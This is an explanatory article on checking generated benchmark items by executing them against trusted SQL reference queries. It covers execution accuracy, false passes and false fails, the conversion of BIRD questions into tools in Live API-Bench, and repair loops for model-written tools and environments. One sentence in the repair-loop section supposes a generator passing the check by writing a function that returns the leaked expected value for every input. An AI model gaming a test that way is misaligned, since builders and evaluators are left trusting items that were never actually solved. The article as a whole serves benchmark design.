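# Checking generated benchmark items by execution against a database query

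## What does it mean to check a benchmark item by running a database query?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. People once wrote nearly all benchmarks by hand. Builders increasingly have language models write the questions, the tasks and even the software tools the tasks require, so they need a way to discard drafts that are wrong. A common way is to run a database query they trust and accept a draft only if running the draft gives the same result. The same comparison is later used to grade models on the finished benchmark.

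### Tables, queries and items

A relational database stores facts in tables. Each row describes one thing and each column holds one kind of fact about it. A small table named school, with five rows, is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong:

| id | name | county | charter | enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | Alameda | 1 | 400 |
| 2 | Birch | Alameda | 0 | 650 |
| 3 | Cedar | Alameda | 1 | 650 |
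| 4 | Dale | Fresno | 1 | 300 |
| 5 | Elm | Fresno | 0 | NULL |

A 1 in the charter column marks a charter school, a publicly funded school that runs independently of its local district. NULL means a value is missing. Elm has pupils, but nobody has entered their number, so the database shows NULL rather than zero.

SQL is the standard language for getting facts out of such tables. In a basic query, SELECT specifies what to return, FROM specifies the table, and WHERE specifies the condition rows must meet. `SELECT name FROM school WHERE county = 'Fresno'` returns two rows, Dale and Elm. Queries can also count, add up, sort and group rows, or join rows from several tables through a shared column. The result is always a table, sometimes with a single cell.

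Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a SQL query. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs*, require that the query reflect what the user meant and return the appropriate result. In tool calling, a model receives a list of functions or web endpoints (APIs), picks one by name and supplies the arguments, for instance `count_schools(county="Alameda", charter=1)`, instead of writing SQL. The function may well run a database query internally, which is how Live API-Bench could turn text-to-SQL questions into tool-calling tasks.

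A benchmark item consists of a question or task, the database or tools it runs on, and the expected answer. For text-to-SQL, *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes the usual item as a question, a "golden query" and a ground-truth result. Most papers call the trusted query the gold query, but reference query is a plainer name. The reference answer is the result that query returns on the benchmark's database.

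Take the question "How many charter schools are in Alameda?" Its reference query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM school
WHERE county = 'Alameda' AND charter = 1
```

Ash and Cedar meet both conditions. Birch is in Alameda but has a 0 under charter, and Dale and Elm are in Fresno. COUNT(*) counts the rows that remain, so the reference answer is a table with one cell containing 2. A model under test receives the question and the database's layout, but not the reference query. Suppose it writes `SELECT COUNT(id) FROM school WHERE charter = 1 AND county = 'Alameda'`. This query is worded differently from the reference but also returns 2, so the model passes. If the model omits the charter condition, its query also counts Birch and returns 3, so the model fails.

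### Why builders want a reference they can run

When someone has typed in an answer beside a question, a reader can only believe it or redo the work. With a query, a reviewer can read the two conditions, see which rows they select, and object to either condition. This hardly matters for a table of five rows, but the databases in BIRD, a large text-to-SQL benchmark, hold 549,000 rows on average, which is too many to check a count by eye.

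The builder can also recompute the answer when the data changes. If a third charter school opens in Alameda, a typed-in answer of 2 is out of date, but the query returns 3 once the new row is in the table. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout in an existing benchmark and ran the old reference queries on them, which produced new reference answers without new annotation. Rerunning queries also carries corrections through to the answers. In September 2023 the BIRD team corrected the errors it had found in its public development set, and according to its website, BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, GPT-4's score then rose from 46.35 to 49.15 percent and ChatGPT's from 37.22 to 42.24.

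Running the queries takes little time. *ReToolSQL* (2026) ran BIRD's 1,534 development questions with eight parallel processes and a limit of 30 seconds per query. Even if every predicted query had taken the full 30 seconds, the whole set would have finished in about 96 minutes. Writing the reference queries takes the most effort, and the method only works where they exist. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that a company whose users type new questions all day has no reference queries for them.

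### Admitting items and grading models

Builders run the check while making the benchmark to decide which items to include, and again after its release to decide which models get credit.

Admission checks vary considerably in strength. For *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had annotators review each other's questions and queries, then ran a script that parsed and executed every reference query. Such a script detects queries that crash, but not those that run and answer a different question. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) used a stronger check in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, which introduced BIRD. Two annotators independently wrote a query for the same question, and the team ran both. If the results were identical, experts picked one of the two queries as the reference. Otherwise, they worked on the queries until everyone agreed. Experts also checked that each reference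 query returned something other than NULL, and adjusted the question if it did not.

Li and colleagues argue that two skilled annotators will rarely get the same wrong result when a database holds many values. This is plausible for accidental errors but less so for misreadings, since two people who misread an ambiguous column description in the same way will get the same wrong result.

BIRD's team keeps a hidden test set of 1,789 questions and runs submitted systems on it. The system in *LuthorSQL* (2026) scored 68.03 percent on that set and 59.39 percent on the public development questions. Its developers say they cannot explain the gap without seeing the test labels. Hiding the references makes it harder to train on the test, but it also keeps outsiders from finding out whether a surprising score comes from the model or from the references.

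A faulty item admitted to the benchmark affects the evaluation of every model tested on it later. A mistake in grading one query affects only one model's result on one question, but if the same mistake recurs for a particular style of query, it can reorder the ranking of models.

### Execution accuracy

The score that comes out of grading is execution accuracy, usually abbreviated EX. Suppose a benchmark has N items. For item n, let Vₙ be the result of the reference query on the test database and V̂ₙ the result of the model's predicted query on the same database. Li and colleagues define

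$$EX = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the two results are the same and 0 if they are not. The 68.03 percent of LuthorSQL means that 1,217 of its 1,789 queries returned the same result as the reference.

This formula gives no partial credit. *SQLMorph* (2026) objects that a query which finds nearly all the right rows but misses one boundary case scores 0, the same as a query that returns something irrelevant. The formula also doesn't define when two results are "the same". Whoever implements it has to choose a comparison rule, and different rules give different scores for the same queries.

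### From comparing text to comparing results

Deng, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, trace the idea of comparing query results to work by Zelle and Mooney in 1996. Other researchers compared the predicted query with the reference as a string of characters, which is simple but too strict. For example, `enrolment > 649` and `enrolment >= 650` select the same schools, because enrolment is a whole number, but the strings differ.

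Yu and colleagues at Yale released Spider in 2018. It has 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases from 138 domains. Eleven students built it in about 1,000 hours of work. Its main metric split each query into clauses (SELECT, WHERE, GROUP BY and so on) and compared the contents of each clause as a set, so the order of conditions did not matter. Yu and colleagues also defined execution accuracy but reported no figures for it. Their task did not require models to fill in values such as 'Alameda', and a query without its values cannot run.

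Matching by clause still rejected correct queries that had an unusual structure. Zhong and colleagues examined 21 systems submitted to Spider's leaderboard and put this error at 2.5 percent on average and 8.1 percent in the worst case. They proposed comparing query results on several generated databases instead, and called the score test suite accuracy. According to the changelog in the Spider (2018) code repository, test suite accuracy became the official metric on 15 November 2020.

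BIRD followed in 2023 and used execution accuracy from the start. It has 12,751 pairs of question and query over 95 databases, which total 33.4 gigabytes and come from 37 professional fields. These databases are far larger than Spider's, which average about 2,000 rows, and they keep the messy formatting of their real sources, such as salaries stored as text with "US$" and commas. GPT-4 scored 54.89 percent on the hidden test set at the time, compared with 92.96 percent for a group of data engineers and database students. By June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 had reached 80.04 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Most later work on checking by execution builds on Spider, BIRD or both.

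### False passes and false fails

Comparing results can go wrong in two directions. A false pass is a wrong query, tool or agent run that the check accepts. Consider this answer to the question about Alameda's charter schools:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM school WHERE charter = 0
```

The query counts the non-charter schools across both counties. Two schools qualify, Birch and Elm, so the query returns 2 and passes.

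A false fail is a correct query, tool or agent run that the check rejects. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, give an example from Spider, where a question asks for the id and name of car makers with more than three models. The database has two columns that could count as the name. The reference query returns the short one ("Ford"), and a model returned the full one ("Ford Motor Company"). The check failed the model's query, though a human judge accepted both. Execution accuracy counts any difference between the two results against the model, but Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, list three possible causes: a wrong prediction, an ambiguous question or a mistaken reference query.

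Papers use different terms for a chance match between a wrong query and the reference. Deng and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) and *ROSE* (2026) call it a "false positive", which treats passing the check as the positive outcome. Liu and colleagues call it a "false negative" in their survey, which makes sense if the positive outcome is catching an error. False positive rates from different papers may therefore measure opposite things.

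### What the method takes for granted

A pass is evidence of correctness only under three assumptions. One is that the reference query is right. Had the builder left `charter = 1` out of the school query, the reference answer would be 3, every correct model would fail, and a model that made the same omission would pass. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimates that 17.5 percent of the 508 questions it examined have a defective reference query, with an interval from 12.2 to 22.8 percent. One of these questions is "Which model saves the most gasoline?" The database stores fuel economy as text, so the reference query sorts the figures alphabetically and returns a Citroën. A model that first converted the figures to numbers got a Mazda. Audits have since counted such errors in BIRD too.

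The comparison rule also has to be right. BIRD's official rule, as *ReToolSQL* describes it, turns each result into a set of rows before comparing. Sets have no duplicates, so `SELECT county FROM school`, which returns Alameda three times and Fresno twice, counts as equal to a query that returns each county once. Sets also have no order, so a query that should list the schools from largest to smallest could return them in any order and still pass.

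Finally, the test data must make wrong queries return different results from the reference query. Two queries are equivalent only if they agree on every possible database, and Zhong and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide this. Agreement on one database is a much weaker condition, because queries that are not equivalent to the reference may also meet it. If Dale is deleted from the school table, a query that omits the county condition also returns 2, because all the remaining charter schools are in Alameda. With Dale present, that query returns 3. The full table is therefore a distinguishing database for that query and the reference, meaning that the two give different results on it. The full table does not distinguish the query that counted non-charter schools from the reference. Adding one non-charter school, in either county, would raise that query's count to 3 while the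 reference answer stayed at 2.

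## How are text-to-SQL questions turned into tools with known answers?

A benchmark of tool calling needs tools that run. Companies keep most of their APIs private, and many public ones charge for access, so researchers cannot easily share them or rerun each other's tests. Text-to-SQL benchmarks come with databases that anyone can download, questions written by people, and a reference query for each question. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues at IBM, 2025; published at EACL in March 2026) converts the development questions of one such benchmark, BIRD, into tasks in which a model calls tools instead of writing SQL.

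The development questions cover 11 databases, which average 7 tables, 73 columns and 358,000 rows. The IBM team built three sets of tools for these databases, called SLOT, SEL and REST. SLOT has seven general tools, and most questions take several calls. SEL splits those seven into many narrower ones. REST has an endpoint for each question, so one call is enough. For all three sets, the team paired each question with a reference solution, a sequence of calls meant to answer it. They kept the question only if this sequence gave the same result as BIRD's reference query.

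### Seven general tools

Each SLOT tool is a Python function that does the work of one part of a SQL query:

| Tool | What it does | Corresponding SQL |
|---|---|---|
| `filter_data` | keeps the rows that meet one condition | WHERE |
| `group_data_by` | groups rows that share a value | GROUP BY |
| `sort_data` | puts rows in order | ORDER BY |
| `retrieve_data` | returns chosen columns | SELECT |
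| `select_unique_values` | removes duplicates | DISTINCT |
| `aggregate_data` | counts, adds up or averages | COUNT, SUM, AVG |
| `transform_data` | alters the values in a column | functions such as SUBSTR |

The design resembles some real APIs in how it filters data. Elder and colleagues point out that the APIs of Google Analytics and of Tableau, a data visualisation product, also have the caller name a field, an operator and a value.

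To produce the reference solutions, the builders used Sqlglot, a Python library that parses a query into a syntax tree, in which each node is one part of the query. Their program then converts the parts into tool calls in a fixed order (joins, WHERE, GROUP BY, ORDER BY, SELECT, aggregates). Sorting comes before selecting because a query may sort by a column that it doesn't return, such as enrolment in a query that returns only school names.

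One of the simpler questions is "What's Angela Sanders's major?" It concerns the database of a student club, where the table member holds people's names and the table major holds the names of their subjects. Each member's row contains the id of a major. With the table names written out in full, BIRD's reference query is:

```sql
SELECT major.major_name
FROM member
JOIN major ON member.link_to_major = major.major_id
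WHERE member.first_name = 'Angela'
  AND member.last_name = 'Sanders'
```

The syntax tree has separate branches under SELECT for the requested column, the join and the WHERE condition. The WHERE branch is an AND with two equality tests beneath it.

The program does the join first, using a function named `initialize_active_data` that matches each member to a major and saves the result as one wide table. The new column names combine table and column, as in `member_first_name` and `major_major_name`. The models aren't given this function because its arguments are complicated. Instead, the evaluation script runs it in advance and the model starts from the joined table. The model therefore doesn't have to identify which tables it needs and how they connect, which is a large part of text-to-SQL. The models did badly even with the joins done for them.

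Next, the program splits the WHERE condition at the AND and writes one `filter_data` call for each test. The query has no GROUP BY or ORDER BY, so those steps add nothing. SELECT becomes a call to `retrieve_data`, and there is no aggregate to convert. In simplified notation, the reference solution is:

```
A = filter_data(start, "member_first_name", "equal_to", "Angela")
B = filter_data(A, "member_last_name", "equal_to", "Sanders")
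retrieve_data(B, "major_major_name", distinct=False, limit=-1)
```

The last call returns "Business", as does the query. Later calls use the labels A and B to refer to earlier results. Every tool except `retrieve_data` saves its output to a file and returns only the file's location, so a model doesn't have to copy thousands of rows from one call into the next.

A model could just as well filter by surname first. The main score, completion rate, allows for this because it is the share of questions on which the model's calls lead to the reference answer. Elder and colleagues also use a stricter measure that compares the calls with the reference solution one by one.

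Some conversions produce tasks that are hard to solve without looking at the data. One BIRD question asks for footballer Kevin Berigaud's defensive work rate on 22 February 2013. The date column stores strings longer than a bare date, so the reference query compares only the first ten characters. The program turns this into a `transform_data` call with start index 0 and end index 10, followed by two filters and a retrieval. It has to shift the start index because SQL counts characters from 1 and Python from 0. The column description doesn't mention the extra characters, so a model that has to write all four calls at once can only guess that they are there, while an agent can retrieve a few dates and notice them.

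### Many narrow tools

SEL moves choices out of the arguments and into the names of the tools. In SLOT, `filter_data` takes a condition with eight possible values, including `equal_to`, `greater_than` and `like`. SEL fixes the condition in advance, which programmers call binding an argument. Each condition therefore has its own tool, such as `select_data_equal_to` or `select_data_greater_than`, with one argument fewer. `sort_data` likewise splits into `sort_data_ascending` and `sort_data_descending`.

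SEL also has many more tools because it has a separate "get" tool for every column in the joined table, while SLOT's `retrieve_data` takes the names of the columns to return. The choice of tools therefore changes from question to question. For the question about Angela Sanders, the reference solution makes two calls to `select_data_equal_to` and one to the tool that gets the name of the major. A question that asks for three columns needs one retrieval call in SLOT and three in SEL, and removing duplicates or limiting the number of rows takes another call.

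Binding can introduce small errors that don't affect any result. The specification that Elder and colleagues print for `sort_data_ascending` still lists `ascending` as a required argument, although the tool no longer defines it. Comparing results with the reference query cannot reveal this error, because the reference solution runs the function without using its description, which is most of what a model under test has to work from.

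### One endpoint per question

REST is named after a common style of web API, in which a program sends a request to an address, called an endpoint, and gets data back. One BIRD question asks for the highest rate of eligibility for free meals among schools in Alameda County. The reference query divides the number of eligible pupils by enrolment for each school in the county, sorts the ratios from high to low and keeps the top one. The matching endpoint, `/v1/bird/california_schools/free_meal_count_ratio`, takes one argument, `county_name`. It returns 1.0 when called with "Alameda", the same as the reference query.

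The language model Mistral-Large wrote these endpoints. The builders gave it BIRD's SQL queries and told it to wrap each one in server code and turn values in the WHERE clause into arguments, so that an endpoint for Alameda would also work for other counties. A further step merged endpoints that did the same job. The builders then ran each endpoint, had another model compare its output with the reference answer, and discarded the endpoint if it still failed after a couple of attempts.

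Using a model saves a lot of design work because it chooses the arguments, sets the output format and writes a description of each endpoint. Elder and colleagues expect at least 12,000 tools once they add BIRD's training questions, more than anyone would want to write by hand.

### Equivalence by construction and by testing

The correctness of SLOT can be argued without test data. If `filter_data` keeps the same rows as a WHERE condition, `retrieve_data` returns the same columns as SELECT, and so on for the other tools, then a correctly converted chain of calls gives the same result as the query on every possible database. The same reasoning applies to SEL, because its tools are SLOT tools with some arguments already filled in.

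The argument assumes that each tool follows SQL's rules exactly, including the odd ones. In the school table from the introduction, Elm's enrolment is NULL. SQL treats a comparison with NULL as neither true nor false, so `WHERE enrolment <> 650` returns Ash and Dale but leaves out Elm. In pandas, the usual Python library for tables, a missing number counts as unequal to 650, so a "not equal" tool that relied on this default would also return Elm. Running every reference solution against its query, as the IBM team did, can expose such differences, at least when a missing value in the data affects the result. Fixing the one function then corrects every question that uses it.

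Mistral-Large could have dropped a condition or confused two columns in any of the 1,250 REST endpoints it wrote, so the evidence that an endpoint is correct comes from running it.

Even with a correct query inside, an endpoint may not work. The sample server code in *Live API-Bench* contains an address ending in `free-meal-ratio/{county_name}`, where any text can take the place of the county. Further down, it declares another that ends in `free-meal-ratio/continuation-schools`. FastAPI, the Python framework this code uses, tries addresses in the order in which the file declares them. A request for continuation schools would therefore go to the county endpoint, which would look for a county named "continuation-schools" and find none. A reviewer reading only the SQL would see two reasonable queries, whereas sending the request exposes the fault at once. (The endpoints that the IBM team lists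 from the finished benchmark have addresses that do not collide in this way.)

The same sample shows a weakness of testing. If the continuation-school query fails, the code catches the error and returns an empty list, so comparing results can't distinguish a crash from a search that found nothing. If the reference answer is also empty, the broken endpoint will pass.

Testing also covers only the inputs that someone tries. A match for Alameda shows that the endpoint answers the original question, but it is weaker evidence that the endpoint would be right for Fresno.

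### What the rules leave out

A chain of filters can express AND but not OR, because each call narrows the table left by the previous one. Suppose the question is which schools are charter schools or have more than 600 pupils. Filtering for charter schools removes Birch, which belongs in the answer because it has 650 pupils. None of the seven tools can merge two tables to bring it back.

The program also rejects CASE expressions, which choose a value for each row depending on a condition, and nested SELECTs, in which one query uses the result of another. Both make the syntax tree branch, so it no longer corresponds to one obvious sequence of calls. Elder and colleagues needed a single reference sequence for each question to score a model's calls one by one. They also left support for BETWEEN for later, although a range is just two filters in a row.

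None of the tools changes the database, because they were converted from BIRD's queries, which are all SELECT statements. Tools that write to the database would also require isolating each run, or one model's changes could alter the next model's answers.

These exclusions removed more than half of the 1,534 development questions from SLOT and SEL:

| | SLOT | SEL | REST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 665 | 651 | 1,257 |
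| Yield from 1,534 questions | 43% | 42% | 82% |
| Tools in the whole set | 7 | 1,256 | 1,250 |
| Average tools offered per question | 7 | 49 | 125 |
| Average calls in the reference solution | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1 |

The REST count is slightly uncertain. The overall total that Elder and colleagues give, 2,583 questions, would require 1,267 in REST.

The higher yield of REST makes sense, since a model can wrap a nested query in server code as easily as a simple one. The difference in yield also means the three scores come from different questions, and those in SLOT and SEL are probably easier. When the IBM team had seven models answer the questions by writing SQL directly, all seven did better on the SLOT questions than on the REST questions, by 4 to 11 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 40 percent on SLOT and 29 percent on REST.

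### How models scored in 2025

Elder and colleagues tested ten models directly, which meant that a model had to write its whole sequence of calls without seeing any results. They also ran four of the models as agents, which made one call at a time, read the result and then decided what to do next, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the best completion rate in each setting, along with the best score for writing SQL on the same questions:

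| Tool set | Best direct model | Best agent | Best model writing SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7% (DeepSeek-V3) | 15% (GPT-4o) | 45% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| SEL | 16% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 17% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 45% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| REST | 47% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 50% (GPT-4o) | 35% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Working as an agent raised GPT-4o's score on SLOT only from 3 to 15 percent, and more than half of its runs got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly.

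Formatting explains a good part of the low direct scores. On SLOT, most failures came from output that lacked the structure needed to link one call to the next. On REST, GPT-4o sometimes began explaining how it would answer the question and never called the endpoint. In one case, Mixtral 8x22B kept writing after its call, inventing and answering more user questions until it reached its length limit. How a model received the tools also mattered. On SEL, GPT-4o completed 9 percent of the questions when the prompt listed the tools as text, and none when it got them through OpenAI's tool-calling interface. A completion rate of 7 percent may therefore understate the share of questions the models understood.

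The comparison with SQL supports this reading. On SLOT and SEL, all seven models with scores for both did better writing SQL than using tools, even though they had to handle the joins themselves. Llama 3.3 70B completed none of the SLOT questions with tools but 45 percent with SQL. Models have seen a lot of SQL in training, whereas the IBM team's notation for passing labels between calls was new to them.

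All seven models did better with REST endpoints than with SQL, the reverse of the previous result, and Qwen2.5-72B went from 27 to 47 percent. An endpoint already contains the reference query with a value or two left blank, so someone else has decided how to interpret the question. The model only has to find the right endpoint and fill in the blanks. Finding the endpoint is harder, because there are 125 to choose from on average. When the builders randomly removed 90 percent of the endpoints but kept the correct one, the GPT-4o agent's completion rate rose from 50 to 71 percent.

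Agents also get a lot of information from the tools' descriptions. In another experiment, Elder and colleagues replaced the names of tools and arguments with labels such as `FUNC_0` and `ARG_1`. Performance dropped by only about 3 percent on REST, where every endpoint has its own specific description, but fell to almost zero on SLOT and SEL, where the descriptions are general.

These scores are for 2025 models. On *VAKRA*, a successor benchmark with different questions, GPT-5.5 had reached about 50 percent on both styles of general tool and 70.4 percent on endpoints by August 2026 (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026).

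### Splitting a query to get two solutions

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built their tools from the nested queries that the IBM team had left out. The Johns Hopkins University researchers wanted to know whether an agent can find another way to do a task when a tool stops working, so each item needed at least two solutions. A nested query provides them because one can run the whole query at once, or run the inner part first and pass its result to the outer part.

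They started from Spider. One of its databases holds a company's personnel records, and one query finds the ids and salaries of everyone who reports to a manager named Payam. With aliases added for clarity, it is:

```sql
SELECT e.employee_id, e.salary
FROM employees AS e
WHERE e.manager_id = (SELECT m.employee_id
                      FROM employees AS m
                      WHERE m.first_name = 'Payam')
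```

A program parses the query with Sqlglot and searches the tree for literals, the fixed values such as 'Payam'. It replaces each literal with a placeholder, which becomes an argument of the new function. It then cuts out the inner query and wraps all three pieces in Python:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `function_985` | a first name | ids of employees with that name |
| `function_986` | a list of manager ids | ids and salaries of employees who report to them |
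| `function_987` | a first name | ids and salaries of employees who report to that person |

Calling `function_987` with "Payam" runs the original query. Calling `function_985` and passing its output to `function_986` gives the same answer in two steps. `function_986` loads the list it receives into a temporary table, which the outer query reads.

This conversion is rule-based, like SLOT, but the functions keep the SQL and let the database run it, so no one has to reproduce SQL's treatment of NULL in Python. It also shows that finding the arguments, which Mistral-Large did for REST, can be mechanical. Wang and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, only to write the documentation. Automatic tests checked that the required fields were present and agreed with the code, and the model had three attempts to fix a failure.

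The tests miss some errors. The documentation of `function_986` describes its input as a list of manager ids, but its query compares `manager_id` with the temporary table using an equals sign. In SQLite, the database system that Spider uses, this comparison checks only the first row, so an agent that passes in three managers gets back the employees of just one. The two solutions still agree because the original query has the same limitation. If two employees were called Payam, both solutions would use only the first.

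Wang and colleagues removed questions whose reference query returned no rows. An empty result makes a poor reference answer because a call with a misspelt name also returns nothing and would match it. They also removed questions whose result had more than 100 rows, to keep outputs readable, and questions without a nested query. This left 413 questions. To get more, they replaced names or numbers in the questions with other values from the same column, such as changing "Shelley" to another employee, and reran the query to get the new reference answer. The enlarged set has 922 questions, with 92 for developing prompts and 830 for testing.

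The agents could call 4,450 functions and had to find the relevant ones with a search tool. Function names were deliberately uninformative so that an agent had to read the documentation and could not rely on code it had seen in training. In half of the experiment, the first correct function an agent tried was switched off and returned a message to that effect, while the other solution remained available.

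All five models did much worse when this happened. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4 to 41.1 percent and GPT-4o from 60.5 to 38.4 percent. Searching was the main difficulty. In 53 to 66 percent of failed runs, depending on the model, the correct function never appeared in the search results. When Qwen2.5-72B had only the three necessary functions in its prompt and didn't have to search, switching one off made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded more often when the remaining solution took several calls (49.5 percent) than when a single call would have been enough (30 percent).

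## How does the loop of generating, executing, retrying and discarding work?

Reading a thousand generated tools takes too long, so benchmark builders use a program to test them against the reference answers. If a tool fails, the model that wrote it generates it again, and after a few failures the builders drop the item.

### The algorithm

```
for each item:
    answer = run(reference query)
    feedback = none
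    repeat up to k times:
        candidate = generate(item, feedback)
        result = run(candidate)
        if result matches answer:
            keep the item and go to the next one
        feedback = error message or "wrong result"
    discard the item
```

Suppose the item is the question "How many charter schools are in Alameda?" and the model has to write an endpoint that counts the charter schools in a given county. On the school table from the introduction, the reference answer is 2. The model's first candidate uses a column named `is_charter`. The table has no such column, so the database returns an error, which goes back to the model. The second candidate uses the right column but ignores the county. It runs but returns 3, because it also counts Dale. The third candidate applies both conditions and returns 2, so the builder keeps the item. With k set to 2, the builder would have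 discarded the item, even though its question and reference query are sound.

Some builders omit the feedback and have the model start afresh each time, which is called resampling. With feedback, the procedure is called a repair loop. An error such as "No such column" identifies what to fix without revealing the answer. "Expected 2, got 3" reveals the answer, so the model could pass by writing a function that returns 2 for every county. "Wrong result" is less helpful to the model but safer, because it leaves out the expected value.

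### The endpoints of Live API-Bench

Elder and colleagues used such a loop to make the REST endpoints of Live API-Bench. The loop has five stages, some run by language models and some by ordinary Python code.

In the first stage, Mistral-Large receives the question, BIRD's SQL query and the intended address format, such as `/v1/bird/formula1/surname?raceid=19`. The prompt includes an example in which the condition `name = 'Pinocchio'` becomes an argument called `movie_name`. The model also has to list the exact call that reproduces each original query, so it writes both the tool and the reference solution.

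The second stage merges duplicates such as `get_Employees` and `get_All_Employees`. Merging before testing is safer because if a merged endpoint has lost a condition that one of its questions needs, that question's result should no longer match.

A program then calls each endpoint and stores the output. For the question about free meals in Alameda County, the endpoint returns a labelled value, `{"free_meal_count_ratio": [1.0]}`, while the SQL query returns a bare `[[1.0]]`. Because of such differences in format, the fourth stage uses a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to decide whether the two results agree.

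In the last stage, the builders keep the endpoints that agree and discard the others "after a couple of iterative attempts". Elder and colleagues don't give an exact limit or say whether Mistral-Large received the error on a retry or started again.

The loop enforces only the requirements it tests. The prompt requires every endpoint to take at least one argument, but comparing an endpoint's output with the reference answer can't show whether it does. One of the endpoints the team lists takes no arguments and returns the mailing street of the school with the most pupils eligible for free or reduced-price meals.

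About 280 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions did not make it into REST. Elder and colleagues do not report how many were discarded at each stage, which would be useful to know because different causes call for different remedies. If most of the discarded endpoints crashed, a better code generator or a few more attempts might have saved them. If the judge rejected good endpoints over their format, the comparison was at fault. If the discarded questions mainly required long, nested queries, the remaining questions are easier than the original set.

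The main text and the appendix also give different counts of what survived. The main text lists 1,257 questions and 1,250 tools, whereas the appendix lists 1,267 tools and 1,250 evaluation items. However, the appendix's own tool counts for the 11 databases add up to 1,250. Most likely the appendix swaps its two labels and the true figures are 1,267 questions and 1,250 tools, which would also fit the benchmark's overall total.

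### What a match proves when the generator has seen the query

Mistral-Large had the reference query when it wrote the endpoint, so a match between the endpoint's output and the reference answer shows that the model wrapped the query faithfully, at least for the input the builders tried. It isn't evidence that the query answers the question, because the output and the answer both come from the same SQL.

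The reference query from the introduction sorts fuel economy as text and so returns a Citroën instead of a Mazda. If a model wraps this query as instructed, its endpoint will return the Citroën and pass on the first attempt. If the model notices the mistake and converts the figures to numbers, its endpoint will return the Mazda and fail. The loop will then discard the item unless the model puts the mistake back in when it retries.

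A match would be better evidence if the generator were given only the question and the database layout. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of 1,000 reference queries are based on a misreading of their question. A generator that copies the query will match good and bad references equally often, so 10 percent of the kept items will still have a bad reference. If an independent generator instead matches 80 percent of the good references and 5 percent of the bad ones, the builder keeps 720 items with a good reference and 5 with a bad one, and the bad share falls to 0.7 percent.

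To get this improvement, the builder throws away 180 good items that the generator got wrong. The improvement also depends on the generator making different mistakes from the person who wrote the reference. If ambiguous questions mislead both of them in the same way, the match rate for bad references might be 50 percent instead of 5, and 6.5 percent of the kept items would have a bad reference. BIRD's double annotation likewise depends on its two annotators making different mistakes.

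Elder and colleagues showed the model the query, which made sense because they wanted tools, not an independent check of BIRD. But when they call their benchmark's final answers verified, they can only mean that an endpoint reproduced BIRD's answer, and the evidence that this answer is right has to come from BIRD.

### Repair loops without a reference query

If a model also invents the database, builders have no trusted query to compare with and have to use a weaker test. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline released in February 2026 that generates practice environments for training agents. Each environment imitates an online service, such as a shop, and has its own SQLite database, ten tasks and about 35 tools. The team made 1,000 environments, each with roughly 2,000 lines of code.

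GPT-5 wrote, in order, the tasks, the database layout, the sample data, the tool specifications, the tool code and the code that checks each task. A program then ran the generated code in isolation. If the code crashed, GPT-5 got it back with the error message, for up to five rounds. To save money, the team accepted errors in up to 10 percent of cases at each stage.

Between 86.8 and 88.3 percent of the database layouts, data sets and code files ran on the first attempt, and the average number of trials was 1.12 or 1.13. This is almost exactly what the average would be if every failure had needed just one retry (for the tool code, 0.868 × 1 + 0.132 × 2 = 1.13), so the limit of five seems to have mattered little. Producing 100 complete environments cost about $57.

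These rates measure only whether the code runs. When the team had two models inspect 100 of the environments, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83 percent. The models estimated that bugs made 14.0 and 11.5 percent of the tasks, respectively, impossible to complete. Most of the bugs were of kinds that a short test run is likely to miss. Manual inspection showed that 44 percent were failures to handle unusual inputs, such as a missing value, and 14 percent were operations that broke a database rule, such as inserting a duplicate where the table allows none.

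The team also repeated the process with two other generators:

| Generator | Tool code that ran | Environments with bugs | Bugs per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 83% | 2.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 89% | 2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77.0% | 100% | 3.82 |

Code that runs can still have bugs. Nearly all of Claude's code ran, but a larger share of its environments had bugs than GPT-5's did, though Claude's had fewer bugs per environment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their loop repairs crashes but doesn't check whether the code's logic is correct, and they suggest adding a model that looks for logical errors. The remaining bugs may be tolerable in training, since only about 4 percent of practice runs hit an error in the environment. They are less tolerable in a benchmark, because a task that no agent can complete lowers every model's score.

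*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) tests its tools more thoroughly. It generates training tasks that span several services, such as booking a restaurant near a hotel in time for a flight's arrival. A coding agent writes each missing tool from its description, some research notes and an initial database. If a tool only reads data, the test checks that the output is correct and that the data has not changed. If it writes data, the test checks for the intended change and confirms it with a further query. The tests also cover invalid inputs and conflicting operations. Failures go back to the coding agent, and an environment is finished only when every tool it needs has passed.

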